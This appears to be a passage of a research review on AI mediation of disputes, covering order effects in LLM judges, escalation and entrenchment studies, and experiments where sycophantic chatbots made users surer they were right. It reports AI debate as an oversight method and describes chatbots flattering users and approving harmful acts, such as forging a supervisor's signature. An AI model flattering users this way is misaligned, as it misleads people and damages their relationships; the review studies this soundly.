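*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) used people as judges, so it doesn't show that models favour whoever speaks first. The study examined a proposal for supervising AI in which two models argue opposite sides and a person decides who is right. Each of 369 people read one six-turn debate about a detective story, in which one model accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect.

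People chose the real culprit 63% of the time when that side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Most of the debates included a deliberate rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon or padding. Among the 72 people who read a debate without such a trick, the figures were 75% and 32%.

This looks like a very large advantage for the first speaker, but the two stories in which the real culprit's accuser spoke first may have been easier to solve than the two in which the accuser spoke second. Balancing the order across only four stories doesn't rule this out, and nobody swapped the order within a story.

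While preparing the study, Liu and colleagues also had six models judge the same debates. In the four debates without tricks, the models sided with the first speaker in 9 of 24 answers (38%), while people did so 71% of the time. The models were also right more often when the culprit's accuser spoke second. The sample is far too small to show that models have the opposite bias, but it is a reason not to assume that models respond to order as human readers do.

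### Models that compare two texts

Most research on order comes from a more mundane task. Developers often ask a model which of two texts is better, for example when they compare chatbots. The classic study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), gave models two very similar answers to a question, then swapped their order. GPT-4 made the same choice both times in 65% of cases, and Claude-v1 in only 24%. When a model's choice changed with the order, it had mostly picked whichever answer came first.

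When Zheng and colleagues also renamed the two answers, the share of cases in which Claude-v1 chose whichever answer came first in both orders fell from 75% to 11%. The model had apparently been biased toward the name "Assistant A" as well as the first position. Labeling the parties to a dispute "Party A" and "Party B" could introduce the same bias.

Some later models show almost no overall preference for the first or second text. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first text's share of wins was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 19.2 for the small model Qwen3 8B. A model could score well on this measure and still often change its answer when the order is swapped, as long as the changes favor the first text about as often as the second.

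A good score on one task also doesn't reliably predict a good score on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 favored one position by only about 4 points in that study, but in Suttle and Lillis's appeals it sided with the second party 59% of the time. *BayesJudge* (2026) gave it pairs of summaries and found a much stronger preference for the second. Of the 908 pairs on which its answer changed with the order, it chose the second summary both times in 794 and the first both times in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer model, had 142 such pairs and showed almost no preference for either position.

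The layout of the prompt may be part of the explanation. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four models chose between summaries of newspaper articles. When the models had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the summaries changed the answer in 24% to 53% of pairs. The favoured summary was usually the one next to the article. With the article at the top, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders in 52% of pairs and the second in both orders in 1%. With the article at the bottom, the figures were 7% and 26%.

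If this carries over to disputes, the model's answer could depend on whose account is next to the lease. A developer could test a mediator with the documents at the end, find that it slightly favours the second account, and reverse the bias by moving the documents to the top.

Order matters most when neither text is clearly better. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found that position bias occurred mostly on close pairs. Zarei and colleagues found that the pairs on which models changed their answer when the order was reversed were hardly more alike than the others, but nearly all their pairs were close. They suggest that models fall back on position when they have to choose and can't detect a clear difference. If they are right, order would matter less when Jane has a read receipt than when it is only her word against John's.

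*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) used moral dilemmas, which are closer to everyday quarrels than newspaper summaries are, and reversed the order of the two possible actions in each. GPT-4o's judgments were fairly stable, while Llama 4 Maverick's were more sensitive to the change.

### From judging to mediating

There seems to be no published experiment that swaps the order of the parties' accounts inside an AI mediation. Hale and Gratch, whose experiment is the nearest, varied who or what did the mediating, not whose account came first. Anyone who expects order to affect an AI mediator is therefore relying on an argument with four premises:

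1. A model's verdict on two accounts can depend on their order.
2. A mediator gives no verdict, but it makes choices that rest on a similar comparison.
3. Order affects those choices as it affects verdicts.
4. The parties don't correct the difference as they talk.

There is good evidence that the order of the two accounts changes many models' verdicts, although the size of the effect varies a lot and may be small in the best models. No published test that swaps the accounts in a dispute seems to cover the leading models of late 2026.

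It is also fairly clear that mediators make comparisons. When GPT-4 replied to Jane and John in LLMediator, it asked John whether he might have missed the message. It could instead have asked Jane whether she might have sent it to the wrong number. Choosing between those questions involves some view of which mistake is more likely. Summarizing a dispute means selecting the facts that matter, and proposing a payment is close to giving a verdict on what one party owes the other. Other things a mediator writes, such as a request for dates when a plumber could visit, involve no comparison.

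Whether order changes those choices is the least certain point, because the evidence is mixed. Being forced to choose may exaggerate the effect. The texts in Yagubyan's study were nearly equal in quality, and the judges' average scores for them differed by less than half a point out of ten, yet the judges still named winners. A mediator that doesn't have to name a winner might write much the same summary whichever account came first.

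But Zarei and colleagues also had models judge the summaries on separate qualities. Even with the best safeguards they tried, swapping the order typically changed the models' judgment of which summary kept the important information 43% of the time, compared with 4% for fluency. Deciding which facts are important is much of what a mediator does when it sums up a dispute.

The tone of a mediator's messages could matter even when the mediator doesn't rule on anything. The AI system in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* made no decisions, but 37% of its messages contained affirming content, compared with 19% of human mediators' messages. People who talked to the AI came to rate their issues as slightly more important, while people who talked to a human mediator came to rate theirs as less important. The affirmation may not have caused this difference, which is also unrelated to the order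 of the accounts.

The parties may well correct a flawed first summary. If it leaves out the plumber Jane turned away last spring, John can say so, and in a long conversation the opening accounts become a small part of the text. But the parties may fail to correct it if the summary sets the topic and John spends the next half hour responding to it, as Cobb and Rifkin would predict from their recordings of sessions with human mediators.

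Order probably sometimes affects an AI mediator's first summary and its proposals, but whether it affects settlements is unknown. The effect on summaries and proposals would be easy to test. A researcher could collect pairs of accounts that people wrote separately, give them to a mediator in both orders, and count the facts, sceptical questions and concessions that each opening message assigns to each party.

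### Running both orders

The usual remedy for judges is to run each comparison in both orders. Zheng and colleagues did this and declared a winner only if the same answer won both times; otherwise, they called it a tie. They also mention choosing the order at random, which takes less computation. Over thousands of disputes, this would favor neither side on average, but Jane has only one dispute, and its outcome could still depend on which order was chosen.

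A shared mediator doesn't pick a winner, so a developer would need to compare its drafts to check for order effects. Suppose Jane wants $400 for her floor. Once the software has both accounts, it asks the model for six drafts, three with each account first, each in a separate conversation. Each draft lists what the parties agree on, what they dispute, a question for each of them and a suggested payment.

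In this invented case, all six drafts include the need to repair the leak by Friday, so the mediator can safely open with that. When Jane's account comes first, the drafts include a question to John about why he didn't reply, and the proposed payments are $280, $300 and $320. When John's account comes first, they include a request for proof that Jane sent the message, and the proposed payments are $160, $180 and $200. The averages, $300 and $180, differ by $120, much more than the $40 range within either order, which points to an order effect.

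If the suggestions had been $300, $180 and $260 in one order and $200, $310 and $230 in the other, both averages would be about $247. The model's answers would vary, but not because of the order.

The mediator can put both questions to the parties, since each is fair and neither depends on who went first. It would do better to leave out a payment figure for now and ask for a repair estimate and a record of the message, because the disagreement between the drafts shows that the accounts alone don't support a number. Proposing the average of $240 wouldn't solve this, since there is no reason to think that the two errors cancel exactly.

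More runs would make the comparison more reliable. Yagubyan found that a judge needed an average of 11 repeats for its majority answer to have a 95% probability of matching the result of all 50 repeats. A few extra calls for each summary may be affordable, but rerunning the model for every message in a live chat could be slow and expensive.

Treating each disagreement as a tie can make the results less accurate. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that running both orders lowered models' accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points on a set of deliberately misleading comparisons with clear answers. When a model was right in one order and wrong in the other, the rule discarded the right answer. If Jane has a read receipt and one draft overlooks it, a compromise between the two drafts would create false balance. The software should check a disagreement against the documents before settling on a compromise.

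Letting a model call two texts equal doesn't remove the order effect by itself. When Zarei and colleagues added only that option, the models' answers differed between the two orders more often in six of eight settings, partly because models called a pair equal in one order and picked a winner in the other. Allowing "equal" and also asking the model to analyse each summary in writing before comparing them cut the disagreement by 44% to 65%, but the models then called most pairs equal in both orders. A mediator could likewise analyse each account separately before comparing them, though it would also need something useful to say when it finds no difference.

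### What a second run cannot repair

Running both orders controls only for the position of the text. If John writes better than Jane, he has that advantage in both orders. If the model favours its user, or landlords in general, both drafts will contain the same bias and agree. That agreement could give the developer false confidence, so the other swap tests are still necessary.

Putting John's account first in the prompt also doesn't undo the influence of Jane's account if he read hers before writing his own. Software can avoid this problem by withholding each account from the other person until both have been submitted.

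Once the parties are replying to each other, most of their messages can't be reordered. If John's fourth message responds to Jane's third, for example, a transcript with the speakers exchanged would make no sense. A developer can still test the mediator by swapping the opening accounts, but can't replay the whole conversation as it would have gone if John had started.

The order of the mediator's summary may also affect Jane and John. Even if the model has weighed both accounts perfectly, a summary that begins "Jane reported a leak five weeks ago" puts her version first, and people, unlike a model, can't be reset to read the accounts afresh in the other order. The mediator could instead start with what both accept, that the flat has a leak and the floor is wet, and then set out where they differ.

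## What escalation and entrenchment are, and how mediators reduce them

A mediator could give Jane and John an even-handed summary of the leak dispute and still leave them on worse terms. They might become more hostile to each other, or each might become more certain of being right, and a mediator can fix one of these problems but miss the other.

Escalation means that a dispute grows more hostile, as each side answers the other in kind or more harshly. Entrenchment means that a party becomes surer of being right and less willing to concede, apologise or repair the relationship. Either can happen without the other. If John answers Jane's messages politely but sounds more certain each time that she never reported the leak and that he owes her nothing, he is becoming entrenched without escalating the dispute. Jane might escalate it by calling John a liar on Monday, yet accept $250 on Tuesday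 because she wants her floor repaired.

### How a quarrel feeds itself

Dean Pruitt and Jeffrey Rubin's *Social Conflict* (1986) describes escalation largely as a spiral in which each party's harsh act provokes a harsh act from the other. Both can sincerely believe they are only responding.

Suppose Jane writes that her floor is ruined because John, her landlord, has ignored her messages about a leak for five weeks. John, who thinks he never got a message, answers that she seems to have waited to report the leak until she could claim money for it. Jane feels accused of fraud, so she replies that other tenants have warned her about him and that she will stop paying rent. John tells her to expect an eviction notice.

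In four messages, the subject has changed from a leak to what kind of people they are. Jane has brought in other tenants, and both have moved from complaints to threats. Pruitt and Rubin saw changes like these as typical of escalation, along with a shift in aims from getting something for oneself to beating the other party and finally to hurting them.

A simple invented model shows why a spiral can grow or die out. If Jane's first message has a hostility of 2 and each reply is 1.5 times as hostile as the last, the next three messages score 3, 4.5 and 6.75. If John instead replies with half the hostility of Jane's messages while she still multiplies his by 1.5, the next four score 1, 1.5, 0.75 and about 1.1, and the quarrel slowly fades. One party's restraint is enough as long as the product of the two multipliers is less than 1. Real people's multipliers aren't fixed, however, and John might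 lose patience and reply with more hostility.

Pruitt and Rubin also described conflicts in which one party keeps pushing for something and the other only defends itself. A mediator who mistakes this for a spiral may ask both to calm down when only one is causing the trouble, which would be a serious error with a controlling partner. Pruitt and Rubin argued that conflict can change how the parties see each other. Once Jane has decided that John is dishonest, she may take even a slow reply as further proof, which could keep the dispute going long after the insults stop.

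Friedrich Glasl, an Austrian conflict consultant, divided escalation into nine stages. In the first three, positions harden, discussion turns into point-scoring, and the parties start acting without consulting each other. In the next three, they recruit allies, try to destroy each other's reputation, and make threats. In the last three, they try to damage each other, and eventually accept their own ruin if it ruins the other side. Glasl thought both parties could still gain in the early stages, and that later stages needed more forceful outside help.

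The stages are useful for noticing how far a dispute has gone, but they don't reliably predict which stages it will pass through or how quickly. Jane and John reached threats in four messages without passing through every earlier stage, and few quarrels about leaks will reach the last three. Glasl's first stage, hardening, is closer to entrenchment than to escalation, since positions can harden without anyone being rude.

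### Angry words in eBay disputes

In the early 2000s, eBay users who couldn't settle a complaint could pay $15 for a human mediator from a company called SquareTrade. *The Positive and Negative Effects of Anger on Dispute Resolution* (Friedman, Anderson and colleagues, 2004) analysed 355 of these disputes, using the complaint and the other party's first response, both written before the mediator became involved. Software measured the percentage of angry words, such as "hate" and "pissed", and two people coded whether each writer seemed willing to resolve the dispute. In 42% of cases, both parties accepted a resolution that the mediator proposed.

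Angry complaints tended to get angry responses, with a correlation of 0.49, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The relationship remained after the researchers controlled for the money at stake and the respondent's reputation. But they had no direct measure of how badly anyone had behaved, so they couldn't rule out that a really bad transaction had made both parties angry.

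Anger had a much weaker relationship with settlement. The correlation for the complainant's anger was −0.11, so it accounted for only about 1% of the variation in whether disputes settled. In the statistical model, this anger appeared to make settlement less likely mainly by provoking an angry response. If that is right, John can prevent some of the damage by not responding angrily to Jane's anger.

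Anger did not make settlement less likely when the respondent already had a bad reputation on eBay. These respondents may have feared more bad ratings or known that they were partly to blame, but Friedman and colleagues could not tell which.

The same data give some support for separating escalation from entrenchment. Anger was only weakly correlated with willingness to resolve the dispute (−0.07 among complainants and −0.10 among respondents), and neither correlation was statistically significant. However, only 4% of complainants and 15% of respondents showed such willingness, so a stronger relationship would have been hard to detect. The coders also counted a seller as willing when he or she offered a refund only if the buyer removed a bad rating, which is closer to an ultimatum.

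In *Sticks and Stones* (2007), Jeanne Brett and colleagues examined the language of 386 eBay disputes. Disputes were more likely to settle when someone explained what had caused the problem, and less likely when someone expressed negative emotion or gave orders. The researchers attributed this to "face", the respect that people want from others. If John tells Jane that his phone was broken that week, she has an explanation for his silence other than contempt. If he orders her to stop complaining, she has to obey or fight back.

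This is a correlation too, and people who already want to settle may try harder to explain themselves. The two studies also drew on the same service, and their samples may overlap, so they are not fully independent.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that a website could hold back the opening comments or let a mediator filter them first. LLMediator's rewording feature does something similar, although a polite rewrite may hide how much something matters to the writer.

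### Making the parties talk to the mediator

In a live hearing, mediators can limit arguments by controlling who speaks and to whom. *Dispute Resolution Without Disputing* (Garcia, 1991) analysed videotapes of nine hearings at a California community programme, involving neighbours, divorced couples, landlords and others. In ordinary conversation, people expect an accused person to deny the accusation at once, because silence looks like guilt. The accuser must then either back down and lose face or repeat the accusation, which makes arguments hard to stop.

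The hearings broke this pattern by making each party wait. In one case, a woman suggested that her neighbour was responsible for paint and rubbish in her car, and the neighbour did not deny this aloud until more than half an hour later. By then the denial was part of the neighbour's own account to the mediators, so the woman did not need to reply immediately.

The parties also addressed their complaints to the mediators, so they referred to each other as "he" or "she" instead of "you". Only 25 of the 321 accusations (8%) blamed the other party in the second person. Speakers softened 191 of the 321 (60%), often by leaving out who was responsible. One man complained about the work on his motor home without mentioning the mechanic. When two neighbours started arguing directly about a parking space, a mediator stopped them and said she wanted no "cross talk".

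Garcia explains convincingly how these rules work, but had no hearings with looser rules for comparison. The parties may also have behaved well because the mediators had asked them to cooperate, or because the same mediators would decide the case if they couldn't agree. Keeping John quiet during Jane's account prevents an argument, but it also lets her define the dispute unchallenged, which is what worried Cobb and Rifkin.

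### Meeting each party alone

Mediators can also talk to each party in private, which they call caucusing. In *The Role of Caucusing in Community Mediation*, Welton, Pruitt and McGillicuddy (1988) had observers code 51 hearings at a centre in Buffalo, New York. Their main comparison used 27 or 28 hearings that included both joint and private sessions. The table shows how often certain behaviours appeared in the parties' statements.

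| Behaviour | Joint sessions | Private sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Swearing and angry displays | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| Hostile questions | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Attacks on the other party's character | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Praise of oneself | 3.2% | 6.7% |
| New proposals | 3.2% | 5.6% |

Open hostility fell in private sessions, though the difference in swearing could be due to chance. Some of this drop is expected because nobody can ask an absent person a hostile question. The parties also suggested more ideas for a solution, perhaps because they could offer a concession without looking weak. But they criticised the other party's character about twice as often when that person wasn't there to object. A private session could therefore sound calmer while making a party more entrenched.

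The mediators also behaved differently in private. They spoke favourably of each side's position about equally often in joint sessions, but in private they spoke favourably of the complainant's position about three times as often as the respondent's, whichever party was in the room. This difference was also of borderline statistical significance, but it suggests that a transcript of the joint session may not be enough to judge a mediator's neutrality.

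Welton and colleagues had no usable measure of what happened afterwards, partly because many parties refused to fill in questionnaires. Two studies for the Maryland courts did follow the parties. The Administrative Office of the Courts' *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (2016) covered 116 cases and 269 participants, mostly in small claims and landlord–tenant disputes. Observers coded each session, either a mediation or a similar settlement conference. Researchers surveyed the participants before and after it, telephoned them about four months later and checked court records after a year.

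Participants who spent a larger share of the session in private meetings felt more pressured by the mediator, more powerless and less satisfied. They were no more likely to reach an agreement. Months later, their consideration for the other person had fallen, and their cases were more likely to return to court for enforcement.

The Maryland Judiciary's *Effectiveness of Mediator Strategies in Custody Mediation* reports a slightly different pattern among 270 participants in 135 custody cases. Those who spent more time in private meetings were more likely to say the mediator respected them and didn't take sides. But they also became more hopeless about the situation and less likely to believe they could work with the other parent, so a mediator could easily mistake the good ratings for success.

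Private meetings may not have caused all of this, because mediators tend to separate people who are already getting on badly. In Buffalo, people in hearings that later included private sessions had argued for their own positions twice as much at the start as people in the other hearings. The small claims analysis adjusted for hostility between the parties, but this probably couldn't remove the problem entirely. Private meetings also took up only 8% of session time on average, so the results may depend heavily on a minority of cases.

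The effect of a private meeting seems to depend on its purpose. *Report of the Task Force on Research on Mediator Techniques* (Wissler, 2017) reviewed 47 studies for the American Bar Association. Meetings held before the mediation increased settlement and reduced later conflict when mediators used them to build trust, but had no effect or made things worse when mediators used them to push settlement proposals. This fits Cobb's advice to meet each party alone first.

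### Settling a dispute without improving relations

Pressing the parties to agree can produce a settlement without improving their relationship. In Wissler's review, pressure and other directive behaviour generally increased settlement or had no effect on it, although a few studies found that it reduced settlement. Nearly all the studies that looked at pressure or criticism found that it either had no effect on the parties' relations and their views of the mediation or made them worse. Private meetings during mediation tended to increase settlement in disputes between employers and unions, but not in other disputes. They either had no effect on later conflict or increased it.

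In the Maryland custody study, "directing" meant setting and enforcing rules, explaining one parent to the other and advocating for one parent's ideas. The more a mediator did this, the more likely the parents were to file hostile motions in court over the next year. This complicates Garcia's claim, since the California mediators stopped arguments by enforcing rules. Strict mediators may annoy people, or the parents who fight most may need the most rules.

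Reflecting had almost the opposite effect. A mediator who reflects repeats what parents have said, paying attention to their feelings and what they care about. Custody cases with more reflecting were less likely to end in agreement, but the parents more often felt that the other had listened, and they became better able to work together, an improvement that was still present six months later. In the small claims study, reflecting made people more likely to say that the other party had taken responsibility and apologised, but had no significant long-term effects. Parents who will share a child for years may benefit more from being understood than two people arguing over a bill.

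The best results came from eliciting, which means asking the parties for their own solutions, summarising these and asking how they might work. In both Maryland studies, eliciting was associated with more agreements and with participants feeling that the other side had listened. In small claims cases, it was also associated with fewer returns to court for enforcement. Wissler found no study that reported a negative effect.

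However, the relationship with agreement is partly a result of how the small claims study measured eliciting. Observers counted summarising agreements the parties had already made, or handing them a written agreement, as eliciting, so sessions that were about to succeed would have scored higher for that reason alone. The later reduction in enforcement cases is harder to explain this way, but mediators may also find it easier to ask cooperative people for solutions, and those people may be less likely to need enforcement anyway.

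Wissler concludes that no type of technique had the same effect in every study, and many studies found no effect. Asking Jane and John what would solve the problem is a reasonable first choice for a mediator, but it may not calm them.

### Six measures and what they miss

Researchers can't observe escalation or entrenchment directly, so they rely on measures that each capture part of what happened.

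| Measure | How researchers usually get it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | Count angry words, code behaviour or ask the parties how they feel | Cold politeness, or anger that a party hides |
| Impasse | Record whether the talks end without agreement | Whether the rejected offer was any good |
| Conviction of being right | Ask how sure each party is, before and after | Whether the party is in fact right |
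| Willingness to repair | Ask whether a party would apologise, concede or try to mend things | Whether they actually do it, and whether fear is the reason |
| Satisfaction | Ask for ratings of the mediator, the process and the result | Rights that a party gave up unknowingly |
| Lasting compliance | Check court records or ask the parties months later | Resentment, and breaches that nobody bothers to report |

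Conviction is the hardest to interpret because people sometimes have good reason to become surer. For example, Jane might find a read receipt showing that John saw her message. Experiments with private chatbots therefore need to show that people became surer without learning anything that justified it.

The same sessions can also look very different depending on the measure. In the Maryland small claims study, participants gave an average of 4.33 out of 5 when asked whether the mediator had treated them with respect, but only 3.26 when asked whether the other party now understood them better. About half the cases ended in agreement, but 58% of the participants who answered said neither side had acknowledged responsibility or apologised.

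One question, about whether the other party needed to learn that they were wrong, came close to measuring entrenchment. Average agreement fell by 0.31 points on a five-point scale. The improvement is small, and mediation may not have caused all of it, because people whose cases didn't settle answered the second survey after their trial.

### Why calm or a signature can mislead

A transcript can be calm because nobody returned to the worst parts of the dispute. In Garcia's hearing about the vandalised car, the complainant also accused her neighbour of shouting abuse at her in the garden, making banging noises and damaging the grass. The neighbour never answered these complaints, and nobody mentioned them again. Garcia sees this as a strength of mediation because a shorter list of accusations is easier to settle, and some complaints are best forgotten. But the two women still had to live in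 the same complex, and two of the nine disputes in the study led to further problems and a second meeting.

People may also sign an agreement for reasons that have little to do with making peace. On eBay, a party could get bad feedback removed only through a SquareTrade mediator and with the other party's consent. Disputes in which feedback was an issue were more likely to settle (correlation 0.22). Some of those users may have settled to clear their records, without thinking any better of each other.

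In the Maryland small claims study, people who reached an agreement were more satisfied that day and more likely to say that the other party had listened. The Administrative Office of the Courts found no significant effect of agreement on long-term outcomes. However, *What Difference Does ADR Make*, which compared mediation and settlement conferences with trials in Maryland, found that settled cases were less likely to return to court for enforcement within a year. Agreements may therefore last reasonably well even if the goodwill between the parties fades.

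An enforcement record would leave out much of what could go wrong between Jane and John. He might pay her $250 on time and then decide not to renew her lease, or she might stop reporting needed repairs until she has a lawyer. A researcher would have to ask them months later how they deal with each other. Later dealings matter much more for a landlord and tenant than for two strangers who once traded a camera.

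## What happens when one party consults a chatbot alone

If Jane tells a chatbot about the leak and it takes her side, she may become more certain that John is at fault and less willing to make peace with him. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 people in total, that tested for both effects. Its first author, Myra Cheng, also led the work on *ELEPHANT*.

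### How often the models approved

Before the experiments, Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models approve of their users' actions. In 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole where Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models cleared the poster 51% of the time on average. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the article, describes a poster who found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. A Reddit user replied that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

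The 51% figure is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. Reddit users had blamed every poster in this set, so any mistake by a model counted as taking the user's side, and deciding by coin toss would have cleared about half of the posters.

The results for 3,027 general requests for advice are more informative because they include a human comparison. People approved of the user's action in 39% of the replies that took a clear position. Cheng and colleagues report that the models' rate was 48% higher, which seems to mean 48 percentage points, or about 87%. These rates leave out replies that were neutral or only implied approval, which made up most of a typical model's replies. When the researchers counted the replies in other ways, nearly all the models still approved more often than people did. The models also approved in 47% of their clear replies to statements about possibly harmful acts,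 such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document.

The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, and the newest model they tested was GPT-5. The rates may be quite different for the models people use now.

### Three experiments with people

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves as the poster in one of four Reddit conflicts. In all four, Reddit users had blamed the poster and GPT-4o had cleared the poster, but participants didn't know Reddit's verdict. Each participant read a reply that either approved of the poster's actions or said the poster was in the wrong, then wrote a message to the other person in the story and answered questions on a seven-point scale.

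Participants said how right or wrong their behaviour had been. They also said whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves so that it wouldn't happen again. The researchers averaged the last three answers to measure willingness to repair the relationship.

In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with GPT-4o, which had one of two sets of instructions. The agreeing version treated the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the critical version treated them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The table compares the two groups.

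| Experiment | People | Sense of being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The percentages are relative to the critical group's average. In the live chat, they imply that the average sense of being right was about 4.2 after criticism and 5.2 after agreement. Average willingness to repair was about 4.9 after criticism and 4.4 after agreement, so people whose chatbot agreed with them still leaned slightly towards making amends.

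The effects were probably larger in the imagined conflicts because the participants knew little besides the story and the reply. Someone discussing a real quarrel also has memories of it, and perhaps a friend's opinion.

The messages participants wrote to the other person are the closest evidence of what they would do. Participants apologised or admitted fault in 75% of messages after criticism and 50% after agreement. But nobody sent these messages, and participants in the first experiment were asked to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, so some may have repeated the verdict they had just read.

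Neither a warm, friendly tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI significantly changed how right they felt or how willing they were to repair things. People trusted the same reply less and rated it lower when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them about as much. A label reminding Jane that she is talking to a machine therefore probably won't protect her from being influenced.

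The effects were stronger among people who saw the adviser as more objective. This is a concern because people often ask an outsider for advice to get a neutral opinion. But the researchers did not control how objective the adviser seemed, and some participants may have called a reply objective because they agreed with it. In their written comments, people described the agreeing chatbot as objective or unbiased about as often as the critical one (7% and 8%).

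People rated the agreeing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the live chat they were 13% more likely to say they would use the agreeing chatbot again for similar questions. They stated this intention after only one session, so it does not establish the dependence mentioned in the article's title. The critical chatbot was instructed to treat their conduct as morally unacceptable, so their preference for agreement is unsurprising, and perhaps smaller than one might expect.

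### What the comparison leaves open

Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned people to replies, so the content of the replies very likely caused the differences. But they compared agreeing replies with critical ones, and did not include a group that received a balanced reply or one that talked to no one.

Without a chatbot, people in the live chat might have rated themselves 4.7 for being right. In that case, agreement raised the rating by about half a point and criticism lowered it by the same amount. If they would have rated themselves 5.2, agreement had no effect and criticism caused the whole difference. Both cases fit the results, but a sycophantic chatbot would have made people more entrenched only in the first.

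The paper acknowledges this gap and explains that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. That is a useful warning for developers who want their chatbots to avoid taking sides, but it doesn't explain why the study had no group without a chatbot, which would have shown how sure people were to begin with.

The two versions of the chatbot differed not only in their verdicts but also in how often they raised the other person's perspective. In the earlier version of their paper, Cheng and colleagues report that the agreeing chatbot did so in fewer than 10% of its replies, and the critical one did so much more often. The experiment therefore can't show whether people hardened their positions because the chatbot agreed with them or because it rarely mentioned the other person. A chatbot that told Jane she had a good case and then asked what John might say could have a different effect.

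Nobody established who was right in the real conflicts either. The researchers chose ambiguous situations with fairly low stakes, such as a partner being upset about a visit to an ex's art show. Some people may have been right to feel surer after the chat, and someone with a controlling partner may already apologise too much. The imagined conflicts can be judged against Reddit's verdict, but there were only four.

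The agreeing chatbot was fairly realistic for its time. When the researchers had GPT-4o and GPT-5 continue the conversations from the live experiment, both approved of the user about as often as the agreeing version did. The experiment therefore compares something like a 2025 chatbot with an unusually harsh one, so the results may overstate the difference a more balanced chatbot would make.

### Would two private advisers push a pair apart?

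If one chatbot can harden Jane, it seems natural to expect that two could harden both sides. The argument has four premises:

1. A chatbot tends to take the side of the person who consults it.
2. When it does, that person becomes surer of being right and less willing to repair the relationship.
3. Both parties consult one.
4. The change lasts until they deal with each other, and affects what they do.

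If all four hold, Jane and John will be further apart after getting advice than before. An invented example shows why it could matter that both consult a chatbot. Jane would accept $230 or more for her floor, and John would pay up to $270, so they have $40 to bargain over. If Jane's chatbot persuades her to hold out for another $30, her minimum rises to $260 and they can still settle. If John's chatbot also persuades him to offer $30 less, his maximum falls to $240 and there is no amount both would accept.

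*ELEPHANT* showed that many chatbots of 2025 tended to take the side of whoever asked, but Isley and colleagues found almost no such bias in several newer models. Even without this bias, Jane's and John's chatbots could back opposite sides, because Jane and John would each leave out different facts.

The *Science* experiments support the claim that agreement hardens people, although criticism may have produced some or all of the difference. The experiments covered only a single session with US participants. If Jane went back to her chatbot every evening for a month, the effect could build up, or it could wear off as she got used to the compliments.

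Disputes in which both parties consult a chatbot are probably uncommon. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey, about one in seven US adult internet users turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people. If these internet users were paired at random, both would do this in about 2% of pairs and exactly one would in about 24%. Partners and friends tend to have similar habits, so the true share of pairs in which both do is likely higher, especially among the young. Cheng and colleagues write that nearly half of American adults under 30 have sought relationship advice from AI, although the survey they cite covered only single people. One party may also start using a chatbot after noticing that the other's messages have begun to sound as if a chatbot wrote them.

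Jane and John could still move further from agreement even if only Jane consults a chatbot. The chatbot may make her less willing to compromise, and her messages may then make John less willing too.

The last premise is the hardest to judge from these experiments, because Cheng and colleagues studied one person from each conflict and measured what that person intended to do. In a real dispute, the other person responds. John might tell Jane that his phone was broken that week, and she might soften at once, or she might paste his explanation into the chatbot and ask whether he is lying.

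Researchers could test this directly by recruiting pairs who are in a dispute and randomly assigning neither, one or both people to consult a chatbot before they talk. They would ask how sure each person was before and after the advice, record whether the pair settled, and contact them again months later. The group in which both consulted a chatbot would show whether two advisers do more damage than one, and the group in which neither did would provide the missing baseline.

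### When a chatbot brings in the other side

The same experiments give some support to the opposite view, that a private adviser can help people make peace. People who talked to the critical chatbot were more willing to repair their relationships than those who talked to the agreeing one. The critical chatbot had only the user's account, but it could still ask the user to imagine the other party's perspective. Cheng and colleagues suggest that such prompting may partly explain the difference, although they did not test it separately.

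A chatbot can probably achieve this without scolding its users. FlowingData's *chatgpt causing relationship issues* (2025) quotes Lembke, an interviewee, as saying that empathy and validation are important but that support "can't stop" there. Lembke thinks a good therapist also helps people see their blind spots and the other person's perspective, and gives them language for calming a conflict. Isley and colleagues' experiment with receptive comments also suggests that people are more willing to listen to criticism when it comes with some understanding, though nobody in that experiment was deciding whether to apologise.

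In Briefly's *More Couples Are Using AI to Handle Their Divorce*, the attorney Jill Seiferth describes people who run a message through ChatGPT before sending it to a former partner, to check that it won't inflame the situation. Seiferth thinks this has helped. Another lawyer, Sean Schmergel, points out that it is much cheaper than paying a lawyer to help draft emails.

This testimony is about people who already wanted to be careful, so it doesn't show what a chatbot does for someone who wants to win. Rewording messages also addresses escalation more than entrenchment, though a polite message from Jane may make John more willing to explain himself.

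InternetUA's *ШІ замінює друзів і психологів у вирішенні сімейних конфліктів* (2026), a short Ukrainian news article, mentions a couple who use ChatGPT during quarrels to discuss their problems more calmly. If both partners type, ChatGPT is closer to a shared mediator than a private adviser. The article also warns that a chatbot with too little information may give categorical advice that makes a conflict worse.

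### What couples and lawyers report

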